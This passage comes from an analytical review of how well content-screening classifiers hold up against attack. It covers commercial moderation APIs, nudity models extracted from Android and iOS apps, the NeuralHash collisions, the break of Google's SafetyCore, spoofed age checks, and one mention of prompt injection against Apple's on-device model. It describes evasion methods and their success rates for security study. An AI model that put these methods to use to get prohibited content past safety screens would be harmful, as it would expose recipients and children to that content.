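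A content screen might lose less accuracy than these models because it chooses between only two classes. For pictures of the same size, the loss was smaller with 10 classes than with 100, and one ImageNet model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. But small losses matter when prohibited content is rare. In the invented batch of 10,000 pictures, the classifier with a threshold of 0.80 caught 90 nude pictures and raised 99 false alarms. If adversarial training made it flag another 1% of harmless pictures, false alarms would double to 198, and the share of correct flags would fall from 48% to 31%.

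Most of the extra computation happens during training. Using a ten-step attack to create each example makes training take about 11 times as much computation. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, which makes the method suitable for phones. The method's main weakness is that it may protect only against the kinds of attack used in training, which *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes as overfitting.

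Input processing is meant to remove an alteration before the picture reaches the classifier, for example by smoothing out fine detail or rebuilding the picture with another network. Paul and Zuzak point out that this takes extra time and memory and can remove useful information from harmless pictures. An attacker who knows the processing step can include it when calculating the alteration. Li, Shan and colleagues found in 2020 that later attacks had broken nearly all defences against white-box attacks, including many that worked by hiding or distorting the gradient.

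Randomised smoothing, which DualShield uses for image matching, is harder to use on a phone. A phone that makes ten classifications a second would take ten seconds to complete 100 runs on each photo, while a server could divide the work among many processors.

### Servers and devices compared

The table compares a content screen on a phone that keeps its results private with a filter on a server that receives readable content.

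| Factor | On-device screen | Server-side filter | Which is more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Attackers hold a copy, though secure hardware can hide it | The weights stay with the operator unless they leak | Device |
| Private testing | Nearly unlimited, and the maker does not see it | The operator can see and limit every query | Device |
| Tampering | The owner may be able to bypass the screen | Users cannot change the filter | Device, if its owner is the attacker |
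| Speed of updates | Each phone has to install the new model | The operator can replace the model for everyone at once | Device |
| Model size | Memory, battery and speed limit it | The operator can use much larger models | Device, but size gives only partial protection |
| Account signals | The maker cannot link attempts across phones | The operator can use earlier flags and similar uploads from other accounts | Device |
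| What the screen can see | Decrypted messages as the user sees them | Nothing inside end-to-end encrypted messages | Server |

Private testing, slow updates and tampering help different attackers. A sender who targets someone else's phone benefits most from the first two. Slow updates help because an alteration that no longer works on updated phones may still work on one that hasn't been updated. Tampering doesn't help this sender, but it may be all that a device owner needs. Someone who wants to force a false match also benefits from private testing, but a false flag that never leaves the phone does little harm.

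Some attacks, such as rewording a scam message once or getting a picture through with a single common edit, do not require the weights or private testing. For these, the quality of the model matters more than where it runs. Secrecy on a server can also fail, as the reconstruction of PhotoDNA showed.

### When the server cannot see the content

Supporters of on-device screening can reply that encrypted services do not have the choice this comparison assumes, because a server cannot classify encrypted messages. For these services, the practical alternative to a weak classifier on the phone may be no content screening at all.

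An on-device screen can be much easier to attack than a server-side filter and still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose people send 1,000 prohibited pictures through an encrypted service, and 200 of these come from people who can always defeat the screen. If the screen catches 90% of the other 800, it catches 720 pictures. A server-side filter catches none, because it cannot read encrypted pictures.

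How convincing this is depends on what the screen is for. If it blurs unwanted nude pictures, most senders probably won't bother to alter them, and each of the 720 pictures it catches spares someone an unpleasant surprise. If it is meant to find organised groups exchanging abuse material, the 200 pictures from people who can always defeat it may matter most. These groups have the strongest reasons to tamper with their phones, and only one member has to work out how.

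Services can also act without reading messages, using group names, profile pictures and reports from recipients. These methods do not expose a classifier to attack, but they cannot blur a picture before a child sees it. The case for on-device screening is therefore strongest when it protects a recipient who wants it to work.

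## Measurements of deployed services and apps

Many of the experiments described so far used models that researchers had chosen, trained or hardened themselves. Researchers have measured systems in commercial use less often. They have tested services that run on servers by counting how many pictures get past them, but their studies of phone apps have mostly counted how many models they could extract from the apps.

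### Seven simple edits against three commercial services

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci and colleagues used about 600,000 queries to test three commercial moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They applied seven simple edits that require no knowledge of the model. Three change a picture's colours in a fixed way, and four add blur or noise at an adjustable strength.

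The researchers compared the companies by submitting the same 1,000 pornographic pictures to each service. Google flagged 985 of the unedited pictures, Amazon 962 and OpenAI 912. The attack success rates below are shares of these flagged pictures.

The researchers limited the blur and noise by requiring a minimum structural similarity to the original picture (1 means identical), measured at several levels of detail. For each limit, they used the strongest tested version of every picture that still met it. They set no limit for the fixed colour edits.

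| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective colour edit | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| The other two colour edits | 1.77% and 3.12% | 0.81% and 1.12% | 1.32% and 4.17% |
| One kind of noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The most effective colour edit got 423 of the 962 flagged pictures past Amazon's service, seven times the rate for Google's. The researchers' rules for counting flags do not explain this difference. They counted a picture as flagged by Amazon if the service returned any warning label, so the edit had to remove every label to succeed. Google's service rates how likely each kind of content is, and they counted only "likely" and "very likely" as flags. A platform with a different cut-off would get different rates, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the companies.

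A determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than these. Each rate covers a single edit, and the paper gives no rate for an attacker who tries all seven and keeps whichever works. The similarity rule may also leave out some successes, because a weaker version of an edit can occasionally succeed where the strongest one fails.

Some of the successes, however, may be useless to an attacker. Alecci and colleagues describe the content as still recognisable after fixed colour edits, but they report no test in which people judged any of the altered pictures. That omission matters more for the noise than for the colour edits, which leave every outline in place, because we cannot infer from a similarity of 0.6 what a viewer would make of the picture. With no similarity limit, one kind of noise eventually got every flagged picture past OpenAI's service and the other got 99.56%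 past it, but some of those pictures may have been too damaged to be of use.

### Which content was easiest to disguise

The researchers tested other kinds of content only on OpenAI's service, which is free to use. The most effective colour edit got 8.11% of the flagged pornographic pictures past the service, 21.47% of flagged memes and 34.66% of flagged pictures from Qu and colleagues' UnsafeBench. They used only UnsafeBench's sexual content, violence and self-harm categories. Averaged over all seven edits, pictures of self-harm got past the service most often, followed by sexual content. Violence was the hardest to disguise at most similarity limits.

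Alecci and colleagues do not establish why. One likely reason is a difference in the service's confidence scores before the edit. The pornographic pictures are similar to one another, and the service flagged 91% of them. It flagged only 23% of the UnsafeBench pictures, some of which are harmless, and 12% of the memes. The flagged pictures in these mixed collections probably include more borderline cases, whose scores have to fall only slightly for the service to stop flagging them.

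The result for memes is weak evidence about hate speech. According to OpenAI's documentation, the hate and harassment categories work only on text, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. The 1,337 memes the service flagged must therefore have triggered some other category, such as violence or sexual content.

The researchers warn against applying their conclusions to other services or to all unsafe content. They tested only evasion, so they did not measure how often the same edits would get a harmless picture flagged as prohibited.

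### What each success costs on a server

These edits draw few flags for each picture that gets through, so they remain practical even if the attacker needs to limit flags. Suppose an attacker edits each picture once, uploads it, and gives up on it if the service flags it. If a share p of the edited pictures pass, the attacker gets an average of (1 − p)/p flags for every picture that gets through. For the noise, that is 1.2 flags at Amazon, 2.2 at Google and 2.3 at OpenAI. By comparison, the low-flag query attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on a commercial nudity detector drew 79 flags per picture.

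The comparison favours the simple edits because it assumes an attacker who does not care which pictures get through. An attacker who needs one particular picture to pass may find that none of the seven edits works on it. For the best colour edit, the number of flags also rises to 11 at OpenAI and 15 at Google, enough for many platforms to close an account.

An attacker can avoid even these flags if the platform uses a service that anyone can sign up for. The attacker can open an account with the same service and test the edited pictures there, so that the platform receives only the finished picture. The provider could still notice the tests in its logs, but it may be unable to tell which platform the attacker is targeting. A platform that runs its own private model does not have this problem.

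### Taking models out of Android apps

No comparable measurement of nudity classifiers on phones appears to exist. Researchers have instead surveyed the models in ordinary apps, and most of those models do tasks other than detecting nudity.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores for an early survey, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They found models in 1,468 apps, 602 of which (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

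Encryption often failed to protect models once an app was running. The researchers chose 82 apps with encrypted models, started the relevant function in 29, and recovered the model from 18. They report this as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%. Many of the other 53 apps required a local phone number or bank account to start the function, so the failure to recover their models is not evidence of strong protection.

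App makers often buy models from the same suppliers, so the 18 recoveries exposed models in 347 apps. The one-off effort of each recovery therefore covered about 19 apps on average. Including the 602 apps without encryption, models were exposed in 949 of the 1,468 apps (65%).

An attacker who has a model may still fail to fool it, as two later studies illustrate. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, attacked ten Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. They used the public originals to calculate changes to pictures, then tried the altered pictures on the adapted versions. This is a transfer attack with an unusually good substitute model. They count all ten attacks as successful, but the apps' models misclassified only 23% of the altered pictures.

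In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) improved the substitute by retraining it for each app's task, and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. They started with 394 apps that contained models and removed 280 that used only a standard Google component and 61 others that did not use an adapted public model. The 38 apps are 72% of those they attacked, but only 10% of those in which they found models.

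The 15 failures do not mean that those models were robust, because some apps lacked the file that lists the model's categories, and for some unusual tasks the researchers could not find enough pictures to train a substitute. Between 56% and 94% of the altered pictures fooled the three apps they describe in detail, one each for recognising banknotes, traffic signs and skin cancer.

These surveys are now out of date, since both apps and the software for running models have changed. More recent counts suggest that models are still easy to obtain from many Android apps. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models in two common formats. *THEMIS* started from 403 Google Play apps that contained models, and in 327 of them (81%) it could extract the model, alter it and rebuild the app around it.

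Encryption still stops some attempts to extract models. In a preliminary test for *THEMIS*, Sun and colleagues' extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. In the original survey, it had failed on 11 of the 29 that the researchers managed to start.

### Models on iPhones

iPhone models long seemed safer, because Apple's format did not give outsiders the learned weights in usable form. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found a way around this. Many apps exist for both systems, and of the 1,883 models they found in 334 iPhone apps, 332 (18%) also appeared in an Android version. The researchers could calculate an attack on the Android copy and then use it on the iPhone model.

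Researchers tested altered pictures on ten models, including the nudity detector in an app for making friends. They ran ten kinds of attack on each model, with ten pictures per attack, and counted an attack as successful only if three doctoral students agreed that the change was hard to notice. The attacks fooled the nudity detector in 76% of cases on Android and 70% on iPhone. Across all ten models, the averages were 72% on Android and 70% on iPhone, so the attacks worked almost equally well on both systems.

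That detector is the closest thing to a content screen in these surveys. However, Hu and colleagues tested the model itself, and the two attacks they demonstrate inside a running app concern gender and bird recognition. A hundred trials on ten pictures also give only a rough estimate. Still, the result suggests a risk for developers who protect a model on one system and ship it unprotected on another.

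In the newest survey, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's system software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. They found readable learned parameters in 368 (32%) and converted 155 compiled models into a form that runs on an ordinary computer. Both totals include copies of the same model from different devices. A few of the 368 may be false positives, because the test for readable parameters was loose.

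One of Apple's models classifies text messages as promotional or "transactional", such as delivery notices. The version for Indian English classified all 20 messages in a test set correctly. After the researchers inserted invisible characters into the messages, it got 13 wrong.

The 13 errors include both evasions and forced matches. The test set appears to have contained ten messages of each kind, so at least three errors must have been evasions and at least three forced matches. Between 3 and 10 of the ten promotional messages therefore got past the filter, a range too wide to be of much use. The researchers say that their percentages describe these 20 messages and are not estimates for messages in general.

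For US English, the same attack changed 14 of 20 decisions, but the researchers had to write their own code to replace a missing part of the filter. In a separate test, Apple's filters labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered phishing messages as transactional. The filters were apparently built to catch advertising, so a scammer may not need an adversarial attack. The researchers checked only the labels, not where a phone would have put the messages.

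Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports about a crash and leaked internal information. Apple decided that none of the reported issues crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the phishing results to Apple, because they considered those a matter of the filter's accuracy.

None of these results concerns Apple's nudity screen. The main public evidence about nudity screens built into phone system software is a single case, *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), in which researchers compromised Google's screen after obtaining its model.

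### Why the two sets of figures cannot be subtracted

Huang and Chen fooled 72% of apps, and 32% of pictures got past Google's server. Because the first figure counts apps and the second counts pictures, the difference of 40 percentage points does not show that phones are less robust.

| Figure | What it counts | How the researchers made the changes | Limit on the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–46% (Alecci and colleagues) | Flagged pictures that passed | Noise, with no knowledge of the model | Similarity of at least 0.6 |
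| 65% (Sun and colleagues) | Apps whose models were open to recovery | No changes to pictures | None |
| 72% (Huang and Chen) | Apps that the attack fooled | Calculated on a retrained substitute | People should not notice |
| 70% (Hu and colleagues) | Altered pictures that fooled one iPhone nudity detector | Calculated on the Android copy | Three people found them hard to notice |

The success rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per app or per picture. In the 2021 study of ten Android apps, it was 100% per app and 23% per picture.

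The attacks also differed in strength. Those on the phone models used changes calculated on a closely related model, which raises the phone figures relative to those for the servers, where the edits were simple and untailored. But the server edits could be obvious, while the changes to the phone pictures had to be nearly invisible, and this raises the server figures. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

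The targets were not comparable either, because all three servers screened for pornography, while most of the apps identified objects, plants or documents. The researchers picked many of the apps because the apps suited their method, so the results do not represent typical apps, let alone a phone maker's own content filter.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone models, that access to a model does not automatically let an attacker exploit the system around it. The attacker also has to control the model's input, which the phone's user normally chooses. This is a good reason to discount many of the app surveys, since a stranger cannot easily get an altered picture into, for example, someone else's skin cancer app. The argument is much weaker for a content classifier that checks pictures sent by other people.

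Even without measurements, it is clear that moving a model from a server to a phone cannot make evasion harder if the threshold stays the same. Any altered picture that fools the model on the server will also fool it on the phone, provided that both receive the same file. An attacker with the phone can use all the server attacker's methods and also test pictures in private. It is not known how much easier evasion becomes, or whether that matters more than the better model that a server can run.

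### A comparison that would settle it

A matched experiment would need at least three set-ups to separate the effect of location from that of model size: a small model on a phone, the same small model on a server, and a large model on a server. If, for example, attackers fooled these models on 80%, 50% and 35% of pictures respectively, location would account for 30 percentage points and model size for 15. Hiding the model on a server might protect a large model more or less than a small one, so a fourth set-up should give attackers a copy of the large model on an ordinary computer.

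All the set-ups should screen the same pictures of legal adult nudity, and the analysis should include only the pictures that every model flags before the attack. The researchers should set each threshold so that every model wrongly flags the same share of harmless pictures, for example 1%. Otherwise a model could look robust only because its operator tolerates more false alarms. The researchers would measure forced matches on a separate set of harmless pictures.

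An experiment comparing servers and phones should set attackers the same limit on visible damage for every system and leave them free to use whatever method works best. People who do not know which system a picture came from should judge whether it still shows the same content. Prescribing simple edits for the server and calculated changes for the phone would repeat the mismatch in the existing figures.

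The test should use the defences of a real product, with an ordinary retail phone that has its protections in place and a server that limits queries, looks for runs of similar pictures and suspends accounts. Zhou and colleagues came close to part of this design when they attacked nine models that run on phones, both directly and through substitute models, but the nine models did not screen content and no server defended them.

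Each team of attackers should receive the same budget of hours and money. The teams should record one-off work separately from work on each picture, and log every flag and lost account. The work records would supply the missing values for the formula F/N + c and show how many pictures an attacker needs before extracting the phone's model is worthwhile. Halfway through, the researchers could update all the models and test how many of the old altered pictures still pass.

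If an attack succeeds on exactly one of the two systems for 30% of pictures, the experiment would need about 230 pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding enough attackers would be harder. Their skill varies, and a team that has beaten the classifier on the phone will have learned something about the one on the server, so several teams would have to attack each system without having seen the other system.

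Google operates both SafetyCore and SafeSearch, so it could arrange much of this without another company's help. Outside teams should carry out the attacks, since Google has an interest in the result.

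## Case reports of on-device screens that were broken

The most direct evidence about phone makers' own content screens comes from case reports, in which outsiders describe how they broke a particular product. A single success shows that a break is possible, but not how often the attack works, how many people use it or how many other products would withstand it. People also rarely publish failed attempts.

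### NeuralHash, 2021

Apple announced its photo-scanning plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). iPhones would check photos for known CSAM when uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage.

In the system described in Apple's security review (2021), the phone would compute each photo's NeuralHash code and compare it with an encrypted list, using cryptography that hid the result even from the phone. It would upload the photo with the encrypted result and a reduced copy, such as a low-resolution version. Apple's servers could open these results only after an account had about 30 matches, and then only for the matching photos. The servers would check the reduced copies with a different, secret hash, and if that confirmed the match, employees would look at the copies. If the employees agreed, Apple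 would close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

Apple based the threshold of 30 matches on the risk of accidental matches. It had compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, 33 times as high, and set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches were independent, an account would need nearly 6 million photos to reach that level of risk. But the assumed rate may have been too low for users with many portraits, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found collisions between different faces far sooner than expected from the code's length.

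The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) reports that the model had been on people's phones since iOS 14.3, which Apple released in December 2020, almost eight months before the announcement. On 18 August 2021, 13 days after the announcement, a developer using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar published a method for making a working copy of the model, though Ygvar may have started work earlier. Within hours, Cory Cornelius of Intel Labs had used it to produce two unrelated pictures with the same code, a beagle and a patterned grey square.

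Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues rebuilt Apple's NeuralHash model from a Mac and compared it with a copy made by Ygvar's method (*Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*). Across 100,000 pictures, the two versions disagreed on one bit out of 9.6 million. The copy was therefore accurate, and laboratory attacks on such copies should also work on Apple's model.

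Apple replied that the recovered model was a generic version, not the one it would use for scanning, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple added that the server hash and human reviewers would catch false matches. Tsai (2021) quotes a call with journalists in which the company said it had designed the system with collisions in mind.

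The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the server hash had been part of the original design. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covers an Apple document that describes the server hash. The article appeared on 13 August, five days before the beagle collision, so Apple did not invent the server hash in response to the collision. But the article also appeared eight days after the announcement, so Apple could have added the server hash in between.

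### Whether Apple's checks would have worked

The argument about a generic version was weak. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. The final version would also have had to run on phones, where outsiders could recover it again. Apple could hardly have kept it secret, because it had invited researchers to inspect the code and confirm that the system did only what Apple promised. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, points out this conflict between secrecy and openness to inspection.

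The server hash was a better defense against forced matches. An attacker could not compute its codes, so pictures crafted for NeuralHash would also have had to fool a hash the attacker had never seen. 9to5Mac describes a small test of this idea by Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow. He gave the beagle and the grey square to CLIP, a different image model, which easily told them apart.

However, Cornelius had made that pair to collide only under NeuralHash. A more careful attacker could craft pictures that fool several substitute hashes at once, and some of these might also fool the server hash. The number would depend on how closely the server hash resembled NeuralHash, and Apple never disclosed that. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish figures on how often the two hashes make the same mistakes, which it could have done without revealing the server hash. Ygvar objected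 that nobody outside Apple could audit a secret check.

Even a small overlap could have mattered, because the attacker needed 30 matching pictures anyway. If 5% of the crafted pictures also fooled the server hash, and the pictures were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 would fool it is 79%. Apple did not specify how many of the 30 the server hash had to confirm before employees looked at the account.

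Those employees would have seen that a picture of a beagle was harmless. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton University, worried more about pictures that match a listed code and also look like possible abuse material to a reviewer, as low-resolution legal pornography might. But he thought the attack less dangerous than some other observers did, because getting a listed code usually means possessing the illegal picture. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". That could still have become expensive, since an attacker who targeted 1,000 accounts could have sent reviewers 30,000 pictures, if the server hash let them through.

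Apple's reply did not address evasion. Only photos that NeuralHash had already matched would have gone to the server hash and the reviewers, so an altered picture that no longer matched would have reached neither. The threshold of 30 matches also made evasion easier. Someone with 1,000 listed pictures could have stayed below it with an attack success rate just over 97%, and someone with 29 would not have needed to alter any.

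Turning off iCloud Photos was easier than crafting pictures to evade the scan, since Apple confirmed that a phone with iCloud Photos off would not hash any photos. Educated Guesswork concluded that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it. The recovered model therefore mattered mainly to people who wanted to keep illegal pictures in iCloud without being caught, and to anyone who wanted to incriminate someone else.

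Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts, and dropped it in December 2022. Apple said at the time that companies could protect children without combing through personal data, according to a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*.

Apple gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group. It wrote that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (Apple, 2023). It feared that data thieves would exploit the scanning, that governments would demand searches for other kinds of content, and that innocent people would come under suspicion. Apple did not mention the collisions in the letter. They came 16 days before the postponement and probably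 added to the pressure on Apple, but privacy groups had objected to the plan from the start.

Apple never deployed the system, so nobody knows how it would have performed against real attackers. NeuralHash itself remains on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Apple has not disclosed what it is used for.

### SafetyCore, 2025

*Breaking SafetyCore* describes an attack by Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine on Google's SafetyCore, which was already in use. The three work at Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are easy to break. Readers can still easily judge the main result, because the paper shows the altered pictures as they appear in Google Messages.

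Researchers recovered the nudity classifier from a Google Pixel 6 running Android 15. Google had not encrypted the model, so the one-off effort was probably small, although the researchers do not say how long it took. Like many phone models, the classifier stores its weights as small whole numbers to save memory, and attackers cannot calculate gradients from these directly. But the phone needs the scale for converting the numbers back into approximate weights, so the file includes it. The researchers used this scale to rebuild the model and noticed no significant difference in its behaviour.

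They then used a standard gradient attack to alter three harmless pictures so that the model classified them as explicit. They sent the pictures to an Android phone through Google Messages, which blurred all three and displayed its nudity warning. This goes further than most of the app surveys because the pictures fooled the finished product, not just a copy of its model.

The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers had already shrunk the pictures to the size the classifier uses and saved them without the kind of compression that would have removed part of the alteration. An ordinary photo would lose some of the alteration if the phone had to shrink it before classifying it.

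They state that the same method makes explicit pictures pass without a blur, but they do not show an example, for ethical reasons. The claim is plausible because gradient attacks on similar classifiers succeeded in both directions in the laboratory, but three forced matches do not prove it, since a model can be much easier to fool in one direction than the other. Evasion is also more harmful than a forced match. When Apple considered forced matches against its own nudity screen in 2021, it reasoned that a child who opened a wrongly blurred picture would see something harmless. At worst, under the design at the time, the parents of a child under 13 would receive a false alert, which they could check on the child's phone.

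Guyomard and colleagues also claim that an attacker can fully bypass the filter whatever the picture shows, because all Android devices share one model. A picture crafted on one phone should therefore work on others with the same version, but an attacker may still be unable to find a suitable alteration for every picture. Guyomard and colleagues report no success rate over a set of test pictures, and their three examples may have been the best of many attempts or the only ones tried. They also acknowledge that adversarial examples may stop working when the model changes.

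In one attack, the researchers tried and failed to reconstruct from the model what its training pictures looked like. They suspect that the pictures were too varied. Success would have been a serious privacy problem for a nudity classifier.

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. It still describes SafetyCore in its help pages as the system behind the warnings, and now lists videos as well as images among the things it can blur. It is not publicly known whether Google has since encrypted, retrained or replaced the model.

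Apple did respond to a comparable report about text. It strengthened the safeguards of its on-device language model in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 after researchers got hostile instructions past them in 76% of 100 tests, according to AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques*.

### Faking the phone's report

The best-documented recent cases of tampering concern age checks rather than content screens. Some age checks work in much the same way as content screens, with a model on the user's device analyzing a picture and a server acting on the result. Under the British plan, an adult could turn off the nudity block by passing an age check, so a teenager who can fake the check would not have to fool the nudity classifier.

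The chat service Discord began testing face scans in 2025. It said the scan ran on the user's device and that nobody collected biometric data, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (2025). Schneier predicted that people would fool the scan with disguises. By July, PC Gamer had passed the check with the face of a video-game character. The vendor says it does not permanently keep selfies, so nobody could review the picture later and correct the mistake. In February 2026, 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* described software that lets users control a computer-generated man in front of the check instead of showing their own face.

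All of these tricks give the model a false picture, but a group of developers found a way to use no picture at all. The user's device sends the vendor's server only measurements of the face and details of how the scan went, not an image. The developers sent plausible values for a scan that had never taken place, and the server could not distinguish them from real ones. A more accurate face model would not have helped, because the attack bypassed the model entirely.

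The developers say the vendor's partner then changed the system, which stopped their method from working and made a new one much harder to find. They resumed work when Discord announced in February 2026 that it would extend age checks worldwide, and published a description of how they approached the new version. There is no public count of how many people used either method.

Discord soon postponed the worldwide launch from March to the second half of 2026. It also decided to accept only vendors that estimate age from faces entirely on the user's device, and said one early partner, Persona, did not meet this standard, according to EFF (2026). Users' privacy worries were justified, since a 2025 breach at an age-check provider had exposed the identity documents and personal data of 70,000 people. But the new rule leaves the server with even less evidence that a scan took place. Discord has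 since changed course again, and a note on its *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* says most users will not have to confirm their age group.

The European Commission had the same problem with an app that lets people prove their age without revealing who they are. The phone scans an identity document, stores the result and later sends websites a cryptographic proof that the user is old enough. In April 2026, hours after the Commission's president presented the app, the security expert Paul Moore showed that he could break it in less than two minutes, according to heise online's *EU age verification app*. On 29 April, the Commission nevertheless said in *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) that the app was ready for use.

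Moore got past an improved version in July. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) describes two methods, which he says he built in minutes with help from the AI model Claude. One is a browser add-on that imitates the app but skips the identity check. The other forwards the website's request to a real phone elsewhere, which returns a genuine proof within seconds. When asked about safeguards, the Commission said that it also relies on parents and that the app is meant to keep children from coming across unsuitable content by accident, to which Moore replied that "the threat actor is the user".

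An imitation app would threaten a content screen on an encrypted service just as much. If the server delivers every message with a "no nudity found" report, a modified program can attach that report to any picture. Secure hardware could prevent this by signing only reports from unmodified software.

An attacker can defeat an age check even with such hardware by forwarding the request to a genuine phone, which returns a correct result for a different person. Forwarding would work less well against a nudity check, because the genuine phone would flag the picture. The attacker would instead have to get a report for a harmless picture and attach it to the prohibited one. The maker could prevent this by tying each report to a code computed from the exact file. But the server receives only the encrypted file, so the recipient's phone would have to check that the code matches the file. When two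 people willingly exchange abuse material, that phone's owner also wants the check to fail.

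## Field records and expert judgement

Researchers and hobbyists carried out most of the attacks in the case reports, often to prove a point. People who spread prohibited material have other aims and rarely explain their methods. The most detailed public record of how they get past content screens dates from 2018.

### Altered adverts on Chinese social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched 4,042,698 images for pornographic adverts altered to get past automatic detection. The images came from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban pornography. An advert has to carry contact details and leave some of the sexual content visible, so their software picked out images with text or a QR code, found the people in them and checked those areas for nudity. It found 4,353 altered adverts. The total is approximate, because in a test on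 500 images, 91% of the software's detections were right and it found 85% of the altered adverts.

Most of the alterations were crude and easy to see. The advertisers added noise to 49% of the pictures, covered part of 35%, rotated 25% and blurred 19%. Changes of colour, added textures and transparency were much rarer. Many pictures had more than one edit, and 816 had at least three.

Four widely used nudity detectors, including commercial ones from Google and Baidu, each caught between 29% and 40% of the adverts, and 35.6% of the adverts got past all four. These figures make the edits look more effective than they were, because the researchers counted a picture only if it had evaded at least one of the four. The platforms had probably also removed many adverts before the researchers could collect them. The study therefore can't give an attack success rate.

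Yuan and colleagues also searched the adverts for optimised perturbations, which are nearly invisible changes that an attacker calculates from a model's gradients or answers. They looked for pictures that seemed almost unaltered but got past all four detectors, and found none. To test their search software, they made 200 such pictures with a gradient attack on one of the detectors, and the software caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of edits.

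This is good evidence about one group of offenders at one time. Advertisers had little reason to hide their alterations, since customers won't mind some noise if they can still see what is on offer. Someone trying to get a picture past both a content screen and a suspicious person might behave differently.

The advertisers also saved effort by reusing content. Of the 4,353 adverts, 3,981 shared their sexual content with at least one other, and 251 accounts posted a single image 4,171 times. Altering a picture takes very little effort per post when it is reused that often.

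Account bans did not stop the adverts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted them, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Yuan and colleagues classified 1,676 of the accounts as hijacked from ordinary users. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that attackers have a strong reason to avoid being flagged because they may lose an account. If the account is stolen, its owner bears much of that loss.

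### What newer records describe

No platform, hotline or police force appears to have published a case of an offender using an optimised perturbation against a content screen. Newer records mostly describe offenders who use places that automatic screens don't reach, and material that isn't on any list.

The Irish Internet Hotline, which takes reports of illegal content from the public, found that sites with child abuse material moved behind paywalls and access restrictions in 2025 to avoid the authorities, according to RTÉ's *Sites hosting child abuse material using paywalls to evade detection*. A paywall keeps out investigators and automated searches without any change to the images.

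British police leaders warned in February 2026 that encryption and AI image generators were giving offenders more opportunities (Jacques, 2026, *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and has it removed, also regards encrypted services without adequate safeguards as a haven for offenders, and asked for such safeguards in its response to a government consultation (IWF, 2026). But many popular messaging apps encrypt everyone's messages, so an offender may use one to avoid detection or simply because other people use it.

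New material gets past a hash list without any alteration. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the charity assessed 514,831 abuse images and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 (62%) were newly identified.

AI image generators could produce an endless supply of unlisted pictures, but these account for a small share of reports so far. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The total is growing, and some members of the international hotline network INHOPE recorded a 2,000% increase in synthetic imagery over 2023, not all of it illegal (INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026)). A classifier may still recognise what these pictures show.

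Police also find altered files that nobody meant to disguise. ADS's *Cyacomb introduces Similarity Matching*, which announces a product meant to solve this problem, explains that messaging apps often compress pictures. Compression changes a file enough to break an exact match when investigators search a seized phone.

The absence of documented perturbations is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them. An investigator who opened an adversarial example would see the usual content and might blame compression for the failed match. A successful evasion also leaves no flag for a platform to study, and Apple's and Google's on-device screens don't send results back to the companies. Still, offenders who can avoid screening by switching services, or get past it with crude edits, have little reason to compute adversarial perturbations.

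### What official evaluations tested

None of the official evaluations published so far appears to have tested an on-device screen, or any other content screen, on crafted inputs.

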